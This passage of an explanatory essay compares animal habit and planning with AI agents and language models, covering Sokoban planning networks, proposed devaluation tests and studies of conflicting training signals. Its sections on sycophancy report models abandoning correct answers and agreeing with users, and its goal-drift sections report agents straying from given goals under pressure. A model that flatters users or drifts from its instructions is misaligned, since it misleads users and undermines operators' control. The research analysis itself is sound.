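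Together, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. While they made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

A plan that can be read from the network's activity might still have no effect on behavior, so the researchers tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to remove the short route from the plan and add the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of similar size worked in only about 30 percent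 of attempts for walking and 4 to 32 percent for pushing. This is stronger evidence than brain scans give about arbitration in people, because changing the plan changed the agent's behavior.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some of its units each correspond to a square and a direction. If the unit for "right" is active at a square, a box there will go right. Learned connections pass this activity to the next square along the route, so they contain part of a model of the game, namely where each push moves a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can form. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

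The researchers then stopped groups of these units from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 channels (sets of units) that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing it to a random 37 of those channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, and doing it to the 37 channels that don't hold routes reduced it by 10.5 percent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

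"Model-free" therefore describes how this network was trained, but doesn't reliably indicate how it chooses. Similarly, an animal's brain circuit might learn to plan even if reward prediction errors train it.

Neither study shows that the network has a second controller. The network still solved some puzzles after losing its stored routes, but it could have been working out a new short plan at each step, so this isn't evidence of a habit. The studies also don't report that disabling two different parts of the network has opposite effects, as damaging different parts of the rat striatum does. The network's units are also laid out like the board, a design that suits this game unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

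### Devaluation and omission tests

None of these studies reports testing its agent with outcome devaluation or an omission schedule. Bao and colleagues mention devaluation but did not test GEMS with it. Devaluation would reveal little about GEMS, because the strength of a habit in GEMS is a fixed number that changes in the outcome cannot affect.

In 2020 Harm van Seijen and colleagues proposed a related test for other trained agents. The experimenter changes a reward in one part of an environment, lets the agent experience the change only there, and measures how quickly it adapts its behavior elsewhere. This resembles teaching a rat, while it is away from the lever, to dislike its pellets. But the test measures how well an agent plans, and wasn't designed to detect a habit competing with the plan.

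The navigation agent would probably do badly on a devaluation test, even though it has a model-based part. That part uses Sutton's Dyna method, so it also chooses actions by looking up stored values. If the beacon became worthless between missions, those values would stay the same, and the agent would still head for the beacon, as a rat acting out of habit would.

An omission schedule would be more revealing, and the scoring rule predicts the result for a simple case. Suppose an agent stands in front of a gate. Going through earns the usual 8 points but cancels the final reward of 100, and staying out earns the 100. Let p be the share of trials on which it stays out. The learned advantage of staying out is 92, and the agent's position is worth 100p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 92p. Late in training the agent almost always picks the higher score, so its behavior settles where the advantage and the push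 are equal:

92 = β(8 + 92p)

With β = 1, p is 0.91, so the agent would lose the large reward on about 9 percent of trials. With β = 2, that rises to about 59 percent. Without the 8 points for the gate, an agent with β = 1 would almost never go through it. The published agent would therefore show a mild form of the pigeon's problem, much of it due to the designers' bonus for entering gates.

The Sokoban network would need different training before a devaluation test. Every target was worth the same throughout its training, so it has no way to represent that one has lost its value. Researchers could train a similar network on puzzles with two kinds of target and show it the current value of each. They could make one kind valuable in nearly all puzzles over a long period of training, then mark it as worthless. If the network kept pushing boxes onto the worthless targets while its route channels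 held a plan for the other kind, it would have acquired a habit that competes with its planning.

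## From 2023: conflicts between training signals in language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The Sokoban network learned from a single kind of reward, but most chatbots go through several kinds of training in turn. Some findings resemble the behavior of the Brelands' pigs, or of rats that press a lever for food they no longer want. So far, each of these findings can also be explained by a single way of choosing, which is simpler than treating the first kind of training as the model's instincts and the later kinds as its learned actions.

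### Four training signals

Training starts with text prediction. For each position in an enormous amount of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability p of the token that came next. The error is −log p, which is about 2.3 when p = 0.1 and 0.7 when p = 0.5. Researchers call most of the later training fine-tuning. Developers first apply the same calculation to a much smaller set of questions with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Next, people, or a model trained to predict people's judgments, compare two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Many developers also reward completed tasks, such as a program that passes its tests.

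These signals can favor different answers. A user with a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, while a reward for correct answers favors contradicting the user. But a training signal is distinct from the controller it trains. The Sokoban network learned to plan from model-free reward, and four signals could all adjust a single way of choosing.

To show that a language model has competing controllers, researchers would need to find two dispositions that favor different outputs in the same situation. They would have to be able to weaken each one separately, just as damage to different parts of the striatum weakens different controllers in rats. They would also need a test that distinguishes conflict between the dispositions from an error produced by only one of them, as omission schedules and outcome devaluation do in animals.

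Such a test must also rule out a plain lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated how well a model could do a task from how well it did the parts, and then measured

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result within its ability − random result)

Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high, a model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm. Most of the models from early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only part of what they had to do. A score below 1 indicates that a model didn't use all of its ability, but not why. Everitt and colleagues also note that counting repeated measurements can't distinguish a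 model that persists deliberately from one stuck in a loop.

### Answers that are probable as text

The oldest candidate is a bias toward likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, which has exactly one right answer. Accuracy did vary substantially with probability.

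In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested o1, an OpenAI model with extra training for reasoning. It did better overall but was still more accurate when the example or the task was probable. It also wrote less reasoning in those cases. Both studies predate the models of 2026 and don't establish how strong the effect is in them.

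A single system could make these errors by decoding a word incompletely and then making reasonable use of word frequency. The errors therefore need not show text prediction overriding a learned skill, as the light overrides the pigeon's knowledge that pecking loses grain. Suppose the partly decoded evidence favors a rare word over a common one by 2 to 1. If the common word is ten times as frequent, it is still the better guess, by 5 to 1.

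Better evidence would be a case where a model writes out every letter correctly and then gives the common word. The right answer would already be in its output, so uncertainty could no longer explain the error.

### A return toward earlier training

Instinctive drift seems to have a closer counterpart in fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to keep the behavior they learned from text prediction and quickly return to it when trained in the opposite direction.

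To test the first claim, they compared copies of a model from successive stages of fine-tuning. They trained the earlier copy on data from the later stage, and the later copy on data from the earlier stage. The later copy had a lower training error than the earlier one in every model and dataset they tried. They attribute this to the amount of data. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the argument, there is far more pretraining text than fine-tuning data, so pretraining influences the model's behavior much more.

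The comparison with the Brelands' animals fails because the earlier behavior returned for different reasons. The pigs drifted while the Brelands were still feeding them for carrying coins, but Ji and colleagues' models went back because the researchers trained them to. That is closer to an animal relearning an old trick faster than a new one. A real counterpart of drift would be a model that gradually returns to an older answer and loses reward by doing so, even though the fine-tuned answer is still rewarded.

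A pull toward the original text also can't be the whole explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on positive film reviews, then reversed the training until the model's behavior scored the same as before. If the reversal had erased the fine-tuning, the reviews should have returned to their original probability. In one series of runs, the reviews' average log-probability per token was −3.000 in the original model. After the reversal, it was −2.893 in a model that had trained on the reviews for 128 steps and −2.874 in one that had trained for 1,024. In the model trained for longer, each token was on average about 13 percent more probable than in the original.

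Models with more of the first training also relearned it faster. Similarly, overtrained rats still know what outcome the lever produces when their pressing no longer depends on that knowledge. But the trace that speeds up relearning can't yet be called a controller, because this experiment doesn't show that it competes with anything when the model chooses a token.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. The usual explanation is that people tend to like answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches the model to please them, which can conflict with what it learned about the world from text. If so, sycophancy is a good example of two training signals favoring different answers.

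In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked when sycophancy appears during training. They used three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training, and gave every copy three tests. In the pushback test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to math and medical questions, and the score is how often the model abandons them. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with the view a user has just stated, so 50 percent is neutral. The advice test measures, among other things, how often a model validates users or avoids giving them direct guidance.

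| Test and model | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
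| Advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before that training. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and it unexpectedly came from the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

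Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. The models also imitated many answers written by other language models that had already been through preference training. Still, the results don't fit the idea that one signal teaches truth and another teaches agreement, because text prediction alone produced models that gave up most of their correct answers under pressure.

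Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that a model treats a user's claim as evidence, like other information in its context (the text it is given), but gives it too much weight. On this account, there may be no separate urge to please. They gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a claim in favor of a wrong option and varied who made it.

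The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. Still, an unsupported claim from the user swayed the models more than the same claim from a neutral third party.

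Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, which made little difference. The comparison is a bit like outcome devaluation, since agreement can't win the approval of a user who never sees it. Hiding the answer should therefore have weakened a plan to please this particular user, but not a habit of agreeing left over from training, so the result doesn't rule out everything people mean by sycophancy. The models were also told in both conditions that only factual correctness counted, so approval may have had little value from the start.

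The stronger evidence against a separate controller for agreeing with users is that sycophancy and acceptance of useful correction vary together. In a mixed set of questions, where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent and 98 percent, respectively. Instructions against sycophancy reduced adoption of both kinds of suggestion. If a separate controller produced agreement with users, it should be possible to weaken it without making the model more stubborn in general.

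### Agents that keep doing what they did before

Language models can also act as agents, using software tools over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as keeping its companies' carbon emissions low, then emails and news stories pressuring it to pursue profit instead. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent spends on stocks that suit its goal. A drop from 80 percent without pressure to 60 percent with it gives a score of 0.2.

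All four agents drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favored low emissions. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced drift. Giving in to persuasion is weak evidence of separate controllers, though, because an agent that weighs everything it reads would do the same.

In another part of the study, which is closer to an animal experiment, the agent first had to make money as a means to its real goal, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target size. At that point profit no longer served the purpose the instructions had given it, somewhat like food after devaluation. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, and drift generally increased with longer practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes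 kept a few stocks it should have sold. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at not buying more of the same kind.

More practice made an action harder to abandon, which resembles overtraining. Arike and colleagues tested which part of the practice mattered. When they replaced it with a single long message of repeated tokens, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's output at every step with the same meaningless sentence, drift increased with the number of repetitions. The agents tended to continue whatever pattern they found in their own record, even one that had never achieved anything.

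This closely resembles Miller and colleagues' theory that habits grow through repetition alone, whatever the reward. But the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. The "habit" also existed only in the text of the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed, so starting a new conversation would remove it. Text prediction also trains a model to continue patterns, so one process can explain both the practice and the failure to stop.

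The four models are also old now, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future ones. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied the same question in coding agents, using comments in the code to urge them to break a rule. The agents drifted more readily in one direction than in the other. The study identifies three likely factors: how well the rule agrees with the model's values, the pressure to break it, and the amount of accumulated text. The influence of values may mean that dispositions from training compete with the instruction, but an agent with a single set of priorities would also give up some rules more easily than others.

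### A key that opens nothing

The candidate most like Pavlovian approach comes from a simple maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a fully visible grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key where it was.

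The model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75 percent went toward the key. In a third version, with two equally short paths, it took the path with the key and picked the key up in 67 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the instructions conflicts with an association learned in training, since keys in games usually mean progress.

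Without the door, the model still reached the goal in 99 percent of runs, and only about 3 percent of its moves were wrong. Random wrong moves would often lead toward the key too, so the 75 percent figure needs a chance rate for comparison. On the grid with two paths, the path with the key was no worse than the other. The model reached the goal in 71 percent of runs there and 76 percent on a matching grid without a key, but with about 100 runs on each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

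A mistaken plan might also explain the detours. The instructions defined the key symbol, so a model could reasonably infer that it might need a key.

An omission schedule could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that touching the key ended the run in failure, and that the model was told this rule and could repeat it correctly when asked. A planner that had merely suspected the key was useful should now avoid it. If the model kept walking to the key, and did so more often than to an object with the same penalty but no such associations, it would be behaving much like the pigeon. Arghal and colleagues' experiment never penalized touching the key in this way, so for now it shows that the key distracts the model, but not that the model would keep approaching it despite the consequences.

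### Memory and copying inside the network

Researchers can look for competing mechanisms directly in a language model. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks which city it is in, the model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from training. Researchers studying this conflict focus on attention heads, small units that each carry information from some tokens to others.

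*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) looked for attention heads that consistently pushed a model toward the capital city it had learned in training or toward the one in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu and colleagues, 2024) traced the conflict in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. A few heads strongly promoted the false word in the prompt, and two promoted the fact. When the researchers disabled those two, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 percent to 0.65 percent.

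Ortu and colleagues noticed that the two heads attended mainly to the false word, which is odd if the heads are a controller for facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) repeated the work and found that this is probably because the heads suppress copying of any kind, including the copying of true statements from the prompt. They are better described as limiting copying than as storing facts. The findings may also be narrow, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that the results on capital cities generalize poorly to other kinds of knowledge.

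Shapira and colleagues ran something closer to a lesion experiment on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy and least to ordinary answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while their reading, factual knowledge and programming barely declined. But the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

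The researchers then repeated the search with examples of trust in reliable sources that contained no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the earlier search. Two searches based on different samples of sycophancy shared 70 to 85 percent, so sycophancy and trust in reliable sources overlap only partly.

This result separates responding to claims in the prompt from the model's other abilities, which none of the behavioral studies did. It doesn't separate pleasing users from learning from them, and it isn't a double dissociation like the one in the rat striatum. A double dissociation would also require that removing a different set of weights make the model rely less on what it remembers and follow the prompt more, while leaving its general abilities intact.

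### How to run a devaluation test

Some experiments have varied what an outcome is worth to a language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing and translation tasks that were identical except for what success would bring, such as lives saved in one country or another. Judges who didn't know the stakes compared the results. A more valued outcome did not reliably lead to better work. An animal acting from habit would show the same insensitivity in a devaluation test, but nothing here shows that the models' effort ever depended on the outcome, so there is no reason to think that practice had made it automatic.

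An older experiment found a contrast similar to that between looking up a value and computing one. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had models choose between slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs from $15 to $36. They then offered new pairs without further feedback. GPT-4 Turbo often chose a machine that had been the better one in its original pair over a machine that paid $3 more on average but had been the worse one in its pair. When prompted to estimate each payoff first, it no longer showed this bias.

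Asking the model for an estimate changed what the same network computed from the same record of payoffs. That complete record was in the prompt throughout, so the model didn't have to rely on anything stored during practice. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had a habit and a planner.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a proper devaluation test. Their example is compulsive behavior, which might come from weak goal-directed control or overly strong habits. An agent based on a language model would learn, through rewards that change its weights, which responses to cues earn which outcomes. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless,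 and test the agent without feedback. During a separate phase, the agent should not be able to make the trained response, for the same reason that rats learn to dislike their pellets away from the lever.

| If the agent keeps responding because of | Effect of longer training | Knows which response earns what? | Silencing the route from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | It ignores devaluation after short and long training alike | Poorly | It still ignores devaluation |
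| Excess habit | It ignores devaluation only after long training | Yes | It becomes sensitive to devaluation |

Language models, unlike rats, have read textbooks in which practice makes animals insensitive to devaluation, so a model may produce the expected result because that is how such text usually continues. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from text, and they show how easily it can mislead. In an earlier study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person who had read those texts would score, and the models predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect either an anxious state or extrapolation from text about how people respond.

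For a trained agent, they recommend a comparison with a "told copy", which is the same model without the training but with a description of it to read. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the training may not have created a habit. Researchers must first check on another task that the copy can use such a description. Even then, a difference in behavior is only moderately good evidence of a habit, because reading about training and undergoing it may have different effects for reasons other than habit.

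Silencing is the most informative part of the test because the agent receives the same input before and after, so extrapolation from the input can't explain a change in its behavior. But the experimenter has to find a route from cue to response that is separate from the agent's knowledge of outcomes, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have parts that researchers can distinguish so clearly.

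They also audited 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or tried to put them into similar states. Most compared the machine with an untreated copy, but only 11 also established what kind of change had occurred and whether it lasted. None of the studies of text-trained machines ran a test that ruled out extrapolation. In nine studies, extrapolation could not explain the result because the agents had never trained on text or because every condition used the same input. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but none was conclusive.

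Two language models coded the audit's studies and no person checked their coding, although the models agreed on the overall class of 41 of the 43 studies. One of the 43 was Schulz's own preprint, which also lacks a told copy. The devaluation test is still a proposal.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A surgeon can damage one part of a rat's striatum without damaging the part next to it, but in a language model every training signal normally adjusts the same weights. Fine-tuning changes the network that text prediction built rather than adding a second one. Training can still produce specialized parts, as the attention heads show, but a signal doesn't have its own part just because it came later.

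A language model also has only one output, a set of probabilities for the next token, so researchers can't tell controllers apart by comparing movements, as they often can in animals. The overtrained rats at Cardiff kept pressing the lever but visited the tray less, and Schwartz and Williams could tell short pecks from long ones. A model may write out a plan before it answers, but the same weights produce both, so a mismatch between the plan and the answer isn't enough to show two controllers.

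No one has identified an arbiter in language models. Shapira and colleagues' models relied more on sources with better records. Arbitration by reliability would produce this behavior, but so would a single process that weighs evidence. Even without an arbiter, there could still be a conflict. The 2006 model of the pigeon adds the strengths of two controllers using a fixed weight, and the contributions of attention heads to the next token also add up.

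The most important difference may be that reward can adjust whatever weights produced a language model's answer, including those shaped by text prediction. The pigeon's tendency to peck at a signal of food, by contrast, is innate, and losing grain weakens it only by making the light a poorer signal. Long enough training on an omission schedule should therefore remove the model's response, as it would remove a rat's model-free habit. To keep a conflict going, researchers might have to continue text prediction alongside the reward, so that one signal keeps restoring the response that the other punishes. The Brelands did this by accident when they fed the raccoon for letting go of a coin, because the food also strengthened its tendency to hold on to coins.
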